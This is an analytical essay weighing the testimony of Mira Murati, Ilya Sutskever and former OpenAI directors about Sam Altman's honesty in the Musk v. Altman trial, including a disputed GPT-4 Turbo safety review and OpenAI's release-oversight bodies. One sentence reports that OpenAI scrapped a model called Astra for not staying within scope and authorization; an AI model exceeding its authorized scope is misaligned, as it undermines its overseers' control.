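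Carelessness is probably the most likely of the three explanations, but not by much. It requires fewer assumptions than a lie and fits Kwon's reported denial better than a misunderstanding does. Two or three documents could change this conclusion, most importantly any messages between Altman and OpenAI's lawyers from before he spoke to Murati. If a lawyer told him in those messages that the review was required, he lied, but if the answer was muddled, he deserves the benefit of the doubt. If there are no messages, the question would remain open because he might have asked in person, and Kwon's testimony would be needed.

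The complete exchanges from which Murati took her screenshots would also help, mainly to establish whether Altman named Kwon. The deployment safety board's records should show who submitted GPT-4 Turbo, when they did so, and whether anyone asked for an exemption. Altman's messages from the following days might show whether he supported or opposed the review, a question Sutskever couldn't answer.

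Some of this may never become public, because American law generally protects confidential messages in which a company's executives seek legal advice from its lawyers, and OpenAI could refuse to disclose them. OpenAI might waive this protection if the messages cleared Altman, but companies are wary of doing so because disclosing one piece of advice can oblige them to disclose more on the same subject.

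### Why Murati didn't call it a safety problem

Murati's account of this episode helps explain why she said, in the report Slashdot excerpted, that her issue with Altman was not about safety. Peters presents the episode as an example of how Altman made Murati's job harder, and Murati seems to have seen it that way too. By her account, Altman gave her wrong information about a company procedure, she had to check it with a colleague and put it right, and no dangerous model reached the public.

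Sutskever's heading has a similar emphasis. He accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion but did not claim that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous.

But the episode was in one sense about safety, whatever Murati thought of it. Safety reviews exist partly because nobody can be sure in advance which models are harmless, and this one took place because Murati didn't take Altman's word. A more junior or busier employee might not have questioned him.

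### Who decides on releases in 2026

OpenAI has since changed its safety arrangements. *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee* (Nover) reports that the board formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to advise it on the risks of powerful AI. The company also has an internal Safety Advisory Group. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, in a letter to Altman (Warren and Trahan), quoted a May 2024 statement by OpenAI that this group reviewed reports on what models could do and made "recommendations ahead of deployment". Both bodies still existed in October 2026, when three former employees wrote to them and to a Mission Advisory Council as the people with "oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI".

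Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. The directors' committee has more power. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

Under these rules, an executive who wanted to release a model against the advisory group's advice would not have to pretend that the lawyers had waived the review. The leadership could overrule the group, and the directors' committee would have to step in. This improves on 2023 in one respect, because an open decision to overrule advice leaves a record that directors can question. But somebody still has to decide whether an updated model is different enough to need a full review, which was the question in dispute with GPT-4 Turbo. If that person relies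 on one executive's word that another has approved, the same thing could happen again, and directors who didn't know that anyone had doubts would have little reason to delay the release.

In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of a new model called Astra, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). This is good evidence that OpenAI's safety standards can affect a launch, but weaker evidence about what would happen if the chief executive wanted to release a model and the reviewers did not.

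Much also depends on whether employees feel free to check what an executive tells them, as Murati did. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three former employees who wrote to the oversight bodies, had worked on safety until OpenAI fired them. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and they called for clear internal procedures. OpenAI defended the dismissals, which it attributed to a "breach of trust", CBS News reported in October 2026. Later that month, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and keep OpenAI's model pause in place until independent oversight existed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

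The surest way to stop an executive from exempting a model from safety review would be to give the decision to someone outside the company. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026, a month after the jury watched Murati's deposition, Altman urged Congress to reject mandatory approval of models before release and instead fund testing by the Commerce Department. Government testers might well find a problem with a model, but without the power to withhold approval, they couldn't stop the company from releasing it.

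## What the messages and documents of 2022 and 2023 show

Lawyers in Musk v. Altman collected notes and messages that Murati wrote in 2022 and 2023, well before her deposition. These records support her testimony about Altman as a manager but add little about his honesty. They also make her own conduct in November 2023 harder to explain.

### The complaints of September 2022

Murati dated her list of complaints September 30, 2022, a few months after she became chief technology officer and two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Field reports that she apparently shared it with Altman, her boss, as feedback. The list included suggestions for how he could do better.

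Her main complaint was about pace and direction. "Constant panic around our projects, people, goals, etc generates chaos and churn," she wrote. In her view, OpenAI's leaders talked about focus but tried to do everything fast, because of constant pressure to change priorities and move people between projects. She also thought that Altman and the other executives disagreed about the importance of the applied AI team, which worked on products.

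Murati also asked Altman to bring his criticism to her directly, because she didn't want "to find out from others". She told him that going around her "undermines the leadership of the company".

Murati also wrote that the goal people at OpenAI cited most often was revenue of $100 million. She described Altman's view as "it didn't matter how we got to this number". Heath quotes a filing in which Musk's lawyers attribute the pressure to Microsoft, which they say told Altman that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to secure its next $10 billion investment. That is one side's account, but the figure matches Murati's, and the two companies had started negotiating the investment that summer.

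The revenue target is probably the most useful item on the list for a lawsuit about a charity turning into a business. But Murati wasn't objecting to business itself. She also wrote that "doing what the users want is not in the DNA of OpenAI", which sounds like the complaint of an executive who wants better products. In text messages to Sutskever and others that year, she argued for getting OpenAI's technology to as many developers as possible, partly to keep its lead. But when a rival, Stability AI, was about to give away a similar model, she didn't want OpenAI to respond by rushing out a release within weeks "at any cost".

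Given the target, she was presumably talking about the early GPT models when she testified that nobody expected the models to become commercial products.

### How well the list matches her testimony

The closest match with Murati's testimony is the word "chaos", which she used in 2022 and again under oath. Her testimony that Altman undermined her also clearly resembles her earlier complaint that she heard his concerns from others. She can't have invented either grievance for the trial, because she wrote them down before Musk sued and before she had her own company. The similar wording is weaker evidence, since lawyers often show witnesses their old documents, and Murati may have reread this one shortly before she testified.

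Murati's testimony about Altman's decisions matches her 2022 complaints less closely. She testified that he dragged decisions out or avoided them, whereas in 2022 she complained of too much haste and too many changes. Both can be true, since a boss who never settles on a priority will keep giving his staff new ones.

In one passage, Murati wrote that she often heard two things from Altman that seemed to conflict. He would complain that OpenAI was moving too slowly, or that some area or person was failing, and he would also say that he didn't know what was going on and might be wrong. The passage doesn't support her later claim that Altman told different people different things, because he said both things to her and they don't contradict each other. Criticizing a team and then admitting he may have misjudged it is tiring for the people who work for him, but it is fairly candid. She proposed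 that he come to her for information and hold in-depth reviews until he understood the situation.

The list only slightly supports the claim that Altman pitted executives against one another. He evidently discussed people's failings with their colleagues, which could easily cause bad feeling, but in the passages Field quotes, Murati did not accuse him of wanting to cause it.

She also did not accuse him of lying in those passages. The list is good evidence for her complaints about management but almost none for her sworn answer that he was "not always" honest. It has no bearing on the later dispute over GPT-4 Turbo's safety review. Still, her not accusing Altman of lying shouldn't count for much in his favor, because few people would do that in a memo to their boss, particularly one about how to work together better. Murati may already have doubted his word and not said so, or her doubts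 may have started in 2023.

### How her criticism reached the directors

By the fall of 2023, Murati had given Sutskever screenshots for his memo about Altman. Isaac (2024) reported in March that she had also approached the board with concerns about Altman's leadership in the weeks before it dismissed him. Murati responded with a note on OpenAI's internal Slack and, according to Fortune (2024), denied having complained to the board. In another article, Fortune (2024), citing The New York Times, reported that the directors had "in part seized upon" her criticism to force Altman out.

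The report and the denial may conflict less than they seem to. If the directors came to Murati with questions and she answered them, she gave them criticism of Altman without approaching anyone. Toner later testified that the directors' conversations with Murati were a significant factor in their decision.

Who started the conversations helps show whether Murati set out to remove Altman, but not whether what she told the directors was true. Her denial deserves some caution because by March 2024 she was working for Altman again and had good reason to play down her part.

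### Interim chief executive

The directors announced Murati's appointment on Friday, November 17, 2023. Robison (2023) reported in *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* that by Sunday she was planning to rehire both Altman and Brockman. Her messages suggest that she had gone further and rehired Altman. When he asked her whether D'Angelo, one of the four directors who had dismissed him, knew this, she said yes.

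It is unclear what job Murati had given Altman, or whether an interim chief executive could undo the directors' decision this way. The directors didn't accept it, and 凤凰网科技 reports that they replaced her with Shear when she moved to bring Altman back. *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* (Meyer, 2023) called her tenure "blink-and-you-missed-it".

### The texts with Altman

Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages over 14 hours, mostly about whether Altman could return. Altman told her that D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to agree to "a configuration". He said that he and Nadella had replied that it didn't work and that they needed to start preparing a "plan b".

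Later, while Murati was in contact with the directors, Altman asked her, "can you indicate directionally good or bad?" He added that Nadella and others were anxious. She answered, "Directionally very bad. Sam this is very bad."

The exchange inspired countless memes, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Murati was telling Altman how the talks about his return were going, and she wanted them to go better. Her reply sounds like a judgment on him when read on its own, but anyone who quotes it as evidence of his dishonesty has misread it.

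Altman asked to join the meeting, and Murati told him the directors didn't want him there. He offered to "just walk away if that helps". She replied that the directors had taken her through "all the reasons and the issues with you". They wanted a new chief executive in place that night, and it wouldn't be her. When Altman asked who it was, she wrote, "New guy is rando twitch guy," meaning Shear. She hoped Nadella could "help undo this".

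Field puts the "very bad" exchange at around 2:30 on Monday morning. That is hard to reconcile with Robison's article, which already names Shear and which Fortune timestamped 11:55 p.m. Eastern on Sunday. The times in the exhibit are probably in UTC. If so, the exchange took place at about 6:30 on Sunday evening in San Francisco.

Altman had to ask who the new chief executive was, so the directors had probably not announced the appointment. Murati was therefore telling the man they had dismissed what they planned to do next. The directors could reasonably have called that disloyal. In her defense, she was also trying to broker a settlement, which required telling each side what the other wanted.

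Her message about "all the reasons" also complicates her testimony that the directors had not been transparent about the dismissal. By her own account at the time, they had explained it to her at some length. She may have meant that they explained it too late or never explained it to the staff. But she knew their reasons by then, and some had come from her, which she doesn't mention to Altman in the messages Field quotes.

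Altman also asked whether it was time to send the directors a letter from OpenAI's employees. Murati said it "wouldn't matter". She told him the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just didn't want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence, the highly capable AI OpenAI was trying to build). Murati was working against the directors, and her summary of their view is hostile. If it is roughly accurate, the directors doubted that Altman could be trusted with a powerful technology, which is a more serious objection than Murati's complaints about his management.

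### The messages to Microsoft

Murati was texting Nadella over the same days. She wrote most of the thread, which fills five pages and runs from November 17 to 21. Both sides marked it as an exhibit (Plaintiff's Exhibit 306 and Defense Exhibit 1048). Presumably, Musk's side wanted to show how deeply Microsoft was involved in OpenAI's affairs, and the defense wanted to show that Murati had wanted Altman back.

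In one message, Murati told Nadella that she was "not putting" her name on something. Field thinks she meant a statement the directors issued that Sunday, in which they stood by the dismissal and said Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company.

If Field is right, this may be the most awkward message for Murati as a witness. She refused to put her name to a statement that Altman had not been open with the directors, and later said under oath that he had not always been honest with her. But the directors had also called their decision "the only path" to defending OpenAI's mission, and Murati disagreed with that. She could have accepted what they said about Altman's behavior and still refused to endorse their decision.

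On Monday she asked Nadella to make a public statement supporting the OpenAI team. "It's very important that we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon," she wrote, referring to Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and to Musk. Musk's lawyers later played her testimony to the jury, but in 2023 she was trying to keep OpenAI's researchers from joining him. The message is also good evidence that she really feared OpenAI would fall apart, because she wrote it well before lawyers questioned her.

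Early on Monday Murati texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign". Scott wrote back, "For real this time?" She said it seemed so, because Sutskever had "signed our petition".

The day before, Scott had emailed Nadella and other Microsoft executives his own explanation of the dismissal. It began with Sutskever, who he said had been "increasingly at odds with his boss, Sam". *The fate of civilization is at stake*, from the newsletter Internal Tech Emails (2026), reproduces the opening of the email. Scott was in touch with Murati that weekend, and it would be useful to know whether she had told him about her own part in the dismissal.

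### The employees' letter

In the petition, OpenAI's employees threatened to quit and join a new Microsoft subsidiary led by Altman and Brockman unless all the directors resigned. Murati was the first to sign. The defense introduced the letter as Defense Exhibit 1046 on May 6, the day the jury watched her deposition.

Field reports more than 750 signatories to the letter, and 凤凰网科技 reports more than 700 out of about 770 employees. Both can be true, and the counts probably differ because they were made at different times. On either figure, more than nine in ten employees signed.

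The signatories criticized the process the directors used to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman from the board. Murati made the same complaint in her deposition, so her position on this point hardly changed. But the signatories also demanded that every director resign, which goes well beyond asking for a fair process.

They also protested that the directors had replaced Murati as interim chief executive "against the best interests of the company". Murati's own name came first on the letter, although by Toner's account she had been reluctant to serve unless the directors could "legitimize" their decision. That doesn't prove she wrote or organized the letter, since her colleagues may have wanted a senior name at the top, but she called it "our petition" when she wrote to Scott.

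### Was she inconsistent?

A hostile cross-examiner could point out that Murati gave Sutskever evidence that helped get Altman dismissed, took over Altman's job, and within two days was helping him get it back. The cross-examiner could add that she criticized Altman to one group of people and supported him to another, which is uncomfortably close to what she accused him of doing. The subtitle of Field's article makes a similar point, that Murati's "receipts" mostly "confuse her own story".

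This argument has some force against her more general accusations, which are harder to check than a specific statement. But Sutskever confirmed at trial that his memo had also accused Altman of pitting executives against one another, so the jury did not have to rely on her testimony alone for that charge.

Murati could have distrusted Altman and still feared that his dismissal would destroy the company. The 2022 list makes this explanation more plausible, because every remedy she proposed in it depended on Altman staying. She wanted him to use the proper channels and inform himself before criticizing people. When she gave directors that kind of criticism a year later, she wasn't necessarily asking them to fire him, and she may not have expected them to.

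Sutskever also changed sides. He had written the memo and voted for the dismissal, but then signed the letter because, as he said in his deposition, he "thought that OpenAI would be destroyed". So two of Altman's main internal critics gave much the same reason for wanting him back. At trial, Sutskever confirmed that he had accused Altman of a pattern of lying.

They also had money at stake, as did most of the people who signed, because a collapse would have threatened the value of their equity. In the text messages about moving staff to Microsoft, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. The fear of collapse may still have been sincere, but loyalty to Altman and concern for the mission weren't the only reasons to sign.

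On balance, the explanation that Murati feared for the company is more convincing than the one that she said whatever suited her audience. The list and her messages to Microsoft both fit the first explanation. In the private messages that Field quotes, she argues for Altman's return but never says that he is honest or that the directors have their facts wrong. Her support for him in 2023 therefore doesn't contradict her testimony about him.

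Her silence about her own part is harder to excuse, because she could have opposed the dismissal and still told her colleagues that she had been one of Altman's critics. Her silence is a reason to be careful with what she says about her own role and motives, and a weaker reason to doubt what she says about Altman.

### What she said in June 2026

A month after the jury watched her deposition, Murati discussed Altman's removal with Bloomberg's Emily Chang in an interview published as *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter* (2026). She said OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't acted quickly. According to The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance*, she said the company would have "imploded" without her involvement.

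OpenAI was certainly in danger, but whether Murati saved it is less clear. She had told Altman that the employees' letter wouldn't matter, and when she told Scott that the directors were close to resigning, she gave Sutskever's signature as the reason. Nadella's offer to hire everyone also put pressure on the directors. Murati may have done a lot in conversations that left no record, but her messages suggest that several people brought about Altman's return.

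The Next Web reports that, looking back, Murati would have pushed harder for more information, more transparency and a better transition plan. If she meant a plan for replacing Altman, she may have thought that OpenAI could survive without him, provided that the directors prepared properly.

Chang also asked Murati whether she still trusted Altman. Murati sidestepped the question and talked about how few people make the important decisions in AI and how few checks they face. In an excerpt published as *Mira Murati on AI governance*, she said that leaders' integrity and character "matter a lot", but that institutional design, decision-making and transparency get less attention.

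A competitor who wanted to hurt Altman could have given a much more damaging answer. Murati's restraint is weak evidence against the idea that commercial rivalry explains her testimony. Her emphasis on institutions also fits what she wrote in 2022, when much of what she wanted was for Altman to go through official channels.

### What the exhibits leave out

Lawyers choose exhibits to help their clients, and neither side needed a complete record of what Murati did in November 2023. Her published messages are mostly with people who wanted Altman back. Any messages she sent Toner, D'Angelo or Sutskever in the days before the dismissal could show whether she encouraged it, warned against it or didn't know it was coming. The thread with Nadella starts on the day of the announcement, too late to show this.

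Much of the important business was probably discussed aloud. The directors explained their reasons to Murati in conversation, and the texts contain only the summary she gave Altman. Nadella wrote little in reply to her, but he may have called.

Redactions can also change what a message seems to mean. GeekWire describes a November 2023 thread in which Nadella, Altman, Scott and Microsoft's Brad Smith discussed candidates for a new OpenAI board. The first public version had the names blacked out. Readers did not learn that Scott's "strong, strong no" referred to Diane Greene, the former head of Google Cloud, until Nadella testified.

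The biggest gap in the record is the year between Murati's list and Altman's removal. Any reply from Altman would show whether he accepted her criticism, disputed it or promised to change. Later complaints from her would show when she began to doubt his word. Without such documents, it is hard to tell how a memo about panic and shifting priorities led to screenshots that Sutskever filed under the heading "Lying".

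## What other witnesses said, and how far they are independent

Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Zilis also gave the jury reasons to doubt Altman's word. All four had sat on OpenAI's board, but only Sutskever had also worked at the company. Altman was supposed to keep the other three informed as directors, whereas he was Murati's boss. These three are good witnesses to what he told the board but weaker witnesses to how he treated his executives, because much of what they knew about that came from Murati.

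### The Sutskever memo

Sutskever's memo about Altman ran to 52 pages, and he wrote a similar one about Brockman. He sent the Altman memo to the three directors who didn't work at OpenAI (D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley) in a disappearing email because he feared a leak. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he kept it from Altman because Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions about him] disappear".

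By then Sutskever had told the three directors what he thought of Altman, and D'Angelo, or possibly all three, had asked him for screenshots to support it. Sutskever had already decided that the directors should dismiss Altman, so his memo is a case for dismissal, though he said he was "pretty careful" about what went into it.

On May 11 he testified in person for about an hour. Reuters reported that he had spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman for the directors, but his deposition describes a less organized effort. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but did not plan it, because a majority of the board seemed too friendly with Altman until several directors left. The request for screenshots came later.

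News reports also differ on how far he vouched for the memo at trial. According to Fortune, he confirmed that he had written it. Reuters reported the stronger claim that he confirmed Altman had undermined executives and pitted them against one another. In the deposition, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked him only whether the "pattern of lying" sentence was his view "at the time", and he said it was.

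Sutskever had conflicting interests. He runs a competing AI company, Safe Superintelligence, but he told the court his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, so a victory for Musk could have cost him a lot of money. He had also said in his deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Musk's lawyers asked to treat him as a hostile witness because of the stake, and the judge refused but gave both sides extra leeway, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. His testimony helped both sides, because he criticized Altman but supported OpenAI's position that Musk had never negotiated any special promises in return for his donations.

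That makes him fairly credible about things he saw himself. But he could hardly have denied writing the memo, so the fact that he confirmed it against his financial interest is weaker evidence of his credibility than it might seem.

### What Sutskever learned from Murati

By his own account, much of the memo was not firsthand. He said that "most or all" of the screenshots came from Murati, including some that showed texts between Altman and Brockman. He also thought he had probably shown her the finished document.

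One passage says that Altman was pushed out of Y Combinator, the startup investor he ran before OpenAI, for "creating chaos, starting lots of new projects, pitting people against each other". This is weak evidence that another organization had the same trouble with him, because Sutskever heard it from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. The deposition doesn't establish how Lightcap knew, so the directors got the story at third hand or worse. The wording is also very close to Murati's own complaints about Altman at OpenAI, so she may have put Lightcap's story into her own words.

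Murati was also Sutskever's source for a claim that Brockman had been "essentially fired" from the payments company Stripe. Sutskever didn't ask Brockman about it. When OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked why not, he said it hadn't occurred to him and that he "fully believed" what Murati told him.

The charge that Altman pitted executives against one another has the same weakness. One of the memo's examples is "Daniela versus Mira", referring to Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Sutskever heard about it from Murati.

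Another section of the memo is headed "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". It includes a screenshot of Murati's review of Altman, which may be her list of complaints from September 2022. If so, she believed that Altman had punished her for it, which would help explain why she later shared material with Sutskever. The memo names a colleague, Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between Murati and Altman. Yoon could have given the directors a less partial account, but Sutskever didn't speak to her and didn't recall the directors discussing whether to do so.

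He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to others, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he didn't know whether they had. Toner was asked about the directors' process in her deposition. According to Robertson and colleagues' summary, the directors had not let Altman or Brockman give their side and had not pulled their personnel files.

The directors had a reasonable motive for keeping their inquiry secret, since Altman could have organized against them if he had heard about it. He quickly did so after they dismissed him. But secrecy meant that the directors relied heavily on people who already had complaints. Sutskever told the court that his fellow directors had rushed and lacked experience.

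Some of Sutskever's memo drew on his own experience. Under "Dario versus Greg, Ilya", he described a dispute from before Dario Amodei left in 2020. Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. This supports Murati's testimony, because it shows Altman putting off a controversial decision well before she became chief technology officer. It also favors the milder explanation of the "pitting" charge, that Altman simply wouldn't choose between people.

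### Why counting accusers is misleading

When Molo cross-examined Altman on May 12, he spent more than ten minutes on people who had called Altman a liar, until the judge wanted him to move on, according to Robertson and colleagues. How much the number of accusers should count depends on where they got their information.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that you think a claim about Altman has a 20 percent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. A colleague then reports that it is true, and she is four times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false. Your odds should rise to 4 to 4, or 50 percent. If someone else who saw the event himself and hasn't spoken to her then makes an equally reliable report, the odds rise by another factor of four, to 16 to 4, or 80 percent.

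But if he had copied her report, he would have said the same thing whether she was right or wrong. His report would add no evidence, and your estimate would stay at 50 percent. The same would be true if ten people had copied it.

Witnesses are usually only partly independent of one another. Sutskever had known Altman since 2015, so his finding Murati's stories believable is some evidence for them, though weaker than a second firsthand account. It would be a mistake to count his experience of Altman both as a reason to believe her and as separate evidence.

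According to the Business Insider report excerpted by Slashdot, Toner told the jury that the directors acted partly on concerns from two members of Altman's inner management team. These were evidently Murati and Sutskever, since Field reports Toner's testimony that their concerns had materially advanced the directors' own. Murati testified to her complaints, Sutskever wrote them down, and Toner testified to having received them. Where Sutskever relied on Murati, a juror would have heard from three people about complaints that had a single source.

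David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid as an expert on nonprofits, added no facts either. He answered hypothetical questions, one of which assumed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Piedmont Exedra reported that he said a board couldn't accept such conduct. But Musk's own evidence contradicted that assumption, because Murati had testified the day before that she put the model through the review.

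### What the directors saw for themselves

Toner said that the process leading to Altman's dismissal began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns. In testimony quoted by Fortune, she said the directors were reacting to "a pattern of behavior" and not to any one incident. Her testimony resembles Murati's, but some of her examples are about the board's own business, and she didn't need Murati as a source for those.

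She described, for example, how the directors found out about the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in other companies. D'Angelo heard questions about it at a dinner and emailed the board to ask how it worked. The directors learned from the replies that Altman owned the fund. Heath quotes her saying that this worried them because he was supposed to be a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Altman told the jury that he had held the fund temporarily, for tax reasons, and never made money from it. Even on his account, the directors could fairly complain that they'd had to ask to find out.

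Another of Toner's examples is weaker evidence about his honesty. Altman proposed giving several hundred thousand dollars to the political campaign of Will Hurd, a former director whom he expected to return to the board. Toner thought this showed "total disregard for the board's independence". The proposal may have been a bad idea, but Altman raised it with the directors himself and dropped it when they objected.

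McCauley said Altman's behavior led to "repeated crisis events" and that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Piedmont Exedra's reporter found her nervous and at times halting. In her deposition, a lawyer asked whether each of six incidents had contributed to Altman's dismissal. She agreed that all of them had, with some qualification about the delay in adding new directors. The directors could know much more about some of these incidents firsthand than about others.

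| Incident | What the directors knew firsthand | Murati's known role |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's delay in adding an AI safety expert to the board of directors | They took part in the discussions | None |
| His claim that the deployment safety board had approved three GPT-4 enhancements | He made the claim to them | None reported |
| A GPT-4 test in India without joint review | He had not told them about it | None reported |
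| The release of ChatGPT | Nobody had told the outside directors in advance | None reported |
| His claim that McCauley wanted Toner to leave | McCauley knew what she had said | None reported |
| His claim about legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo | They saw screenshots | Supplied the screenshots |

Only the account of the GPT-4 Turbo incident is known to have come from Murati. Trial coverage doesn't explain how the directors learned the truth about the enhancements or the Indian test, so she could have helped them learn it. Still, the directors had reasons to distrust Altman that don't depend on her.

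The Indian test is McCauley's best example of a launch that went wrong. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* calls it one of the "red flags" that led to Altman's dismissal. Not telling the directors about the test was a serious lapse, but it is less clearly a lie, because the lawyer said Altman had failed to disclose the test, not that he had denied it.

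McCauley also gave the harshest general description of OpenAI under Altman, "a culture of lying and a culture of deceit", in which employees copied him. She was repeating what people had told her, since the fuller quotation that Heath gives includes the words "as was being reported to me". Those people could well include Murati and Sutskever. Her agreement with Toner is not fully independent evidence either, because the two served on the board together, dismissed Altman together, and co-wrote an article about it for The Economist in 2024.

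Both women also lost their seats when Altman returned, so they have a reason to show they were right to dismiss him. OpenAI's lawyers suggested another motive for Toner. Eddy asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy is married to Daniela Amodei. Eddy also asked about an October 2023 article by Toner. Sutskever recalled that it praised Anthropic and thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director.

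The weekend after the dismissal, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever remembered Toner as the most supportive. Toner testified that the merger was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". This isn't evidence that she made up her examples, though it may raise the question of whether she preferred Anthropic all along. She had also said much the same well before the trial, if anything in stronger terms than the quotations from her testimony. Fortune (2024) reported that in May 2024 she accused Altman on a podcast of "in some cases outright lying to the board".

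### Zilis and the release of ChatGPT

Zilis left the board before Altman's dismissal and played no part in it. She testified that OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 "without any semblance of board communication", and that this was the first concern about Altman she raised inside the company. She said the entire board was extremely concerned, but Altman and Brockman were both directors, so she must have meant the directors who didn't run OpenAI.

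Toner gave similar testimony, although reporters give different details. Robertson and colleagues report that she found out from screenshots on Twitter. Business Insider reports that she first heard because an employee asked another director whether the board knew. Both may have happened. Toner said she wasn't surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things".

McCauley is the third former director to complain about the same silence, and each of the three could know firsthand that nobody had told her. Their accounts are strong evidence that it happened, but they concern a single event and don't establish a habit. The event was also an omission, so it is weak evidence about whether Altman would make a false statement when asked a question.

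Zilis has closer ties to Musk than any of the other witnesses. He is the father of her children, and his lawyers represented her at the trial. Robertson (2026) reported on messages in which Musk asked her to stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI to keep information flowing to him. She denied funneling information to Musk, according to Particle.news' *Ex-CTO Challenges Altman’s Candor as Zilis Details Tesla Pitch in Musk–OpenAI Trial*. Despite her ties to Musk, she had stayed on friendly terms with Altman. When the directors dismissed him, she texted him, "I care about you as a person first and foremost."

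A juror could ignore Zilis completely and still believe the ChatGPT complaint because of Toner and McCauley. Her ties to Musk would be a serious problem if she were the only witness to it.

Zilis was also uneasy about a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion, a fusion energy company in which both Altman and Brockman had invested. But both men had told the directors about their investments. Zilis was questioning whether OpenAI should bet on an unproven technology, and her discomfort isn't evidence that Altman was dishonest.

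### Telling different people different things

Murati's most detailed general complaint was that Altman would say one thing to one person and something else to another. Three incidents in the other testimony fit that description, and she is not known to be the source for any of them.

In April 2023 Altman emailed the directors to say that D'Angelo had a conflict of interest and should probably step down. D'Angelo's company, Quora, had a product that used language models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner was surprised, because the directors had agreed that only training such models would disqualify a director. When she objected, Brockman gave a different reason, that D'Angelo was causing communication problems inside OpenAI. She then spoke to Altman by phone, and he agreed to raise those problems with D'Angelo. She later found out that he had either not had the conversation or had complained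 only that Quora's product used Anthropic's models.

Toner is a firsthand witness to the emails and the phone call. She presumably learned the rest from D'Angelo, and she wavers about what Altman said to him. D'Angelo could settle it, but Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* doesn't list him among the witnesses from the first two weeks. Altman might also have meant to have the conversation and then avoided it, as people often do with awkward conversations.

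The incident over Toner's board seat is more serious. After her article appeared, Altman reportedly told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board. McCauley denied saying this. If Sutskever heard Altman correctly, Altman invented or badly distorted a colleague's opinion, much as Murati said he did with the lawyers' opinion on GPT-4 Turbo.

The evidence is incomplete here too, because McCauley knows what she said, but only Sutskever could testify to what Altman told him. When Eddy asked Sutskever about discussing Toner's possible departure with Altman, he said, "I don't remember the specifics." He may have remembered more elsewhere in his testimony. He also admitted that he had at one point supported asking Toner to leave, so he wasn't a neutral listener.

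Sutskever is also the witness for the third incident, in which Altman gave him and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting accounts of how the company would be run. Sutskever knew firsthand what Altman had told him, but he may have learned from Pachocki what Altman had told Pachocki. Pachocki evidently didn't think too badly of Altman, because he resigned in support of Altman on the day of the dismissal.

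None of these incidents is conclusive, but they involve different subjects and different people, and the directors learned of them in different ways. They support Murati's complaint far better than the memo's screenshots do. They are still less independent than the illustration assumed, because the witnesses talked to one another in 2023 and may have come to interpret ambiguous events the same way.

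### People who vouched for Altman

Bret Taylor, who became chairman of OpenAI's board after Altman's return, testified on the same day as Sutskever. He said of Altman, "He's been forthright with me and the other board members." Taylor gave the example of a 2024 deal with Reddit, in which Altman owned a stake. Altman recused himself from approving it, and stepped in only to calm things down when the negotiations were heading toward a lawsuit.

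This deserves some weight, because a chairman is well placed to notice if the chief executive keeps things from him, and Taylor had been in the job for well over two years. But he is also chairman of a company that Musk was suing. McCauley said in her deposition that she had doubted whether he could be impartial about Altman, who had earlier proposed him as a director. She recalled Taylor saying that he had known Altman for a very long time and had many connections to him. Sutskever, however, said he had no reason to question Taylor's independence.

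Taylor's testimony doesn't contradict that of the former directors, because he wasn't there in 2022 and 2023. Altman may have behaved better toward directors after the previous ones dismissed him for a lack of candor, but that wouldn't make the earlier complaints false.

Nadella said less about Altman's character. He testified that he "never got clarity" about what the lack of candor had been, and called the directors' handling of the dismissal "amateur city". This is a fair criticism of how they explained themselves, but it isn't evidence about whether Altman had been candid with them. Billions of dollars of Microsoft's money also depended on OpenAI's stability. The employees' letter likewise shows little more than that they wanted Altman back.

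### Toner's criticism of Murati

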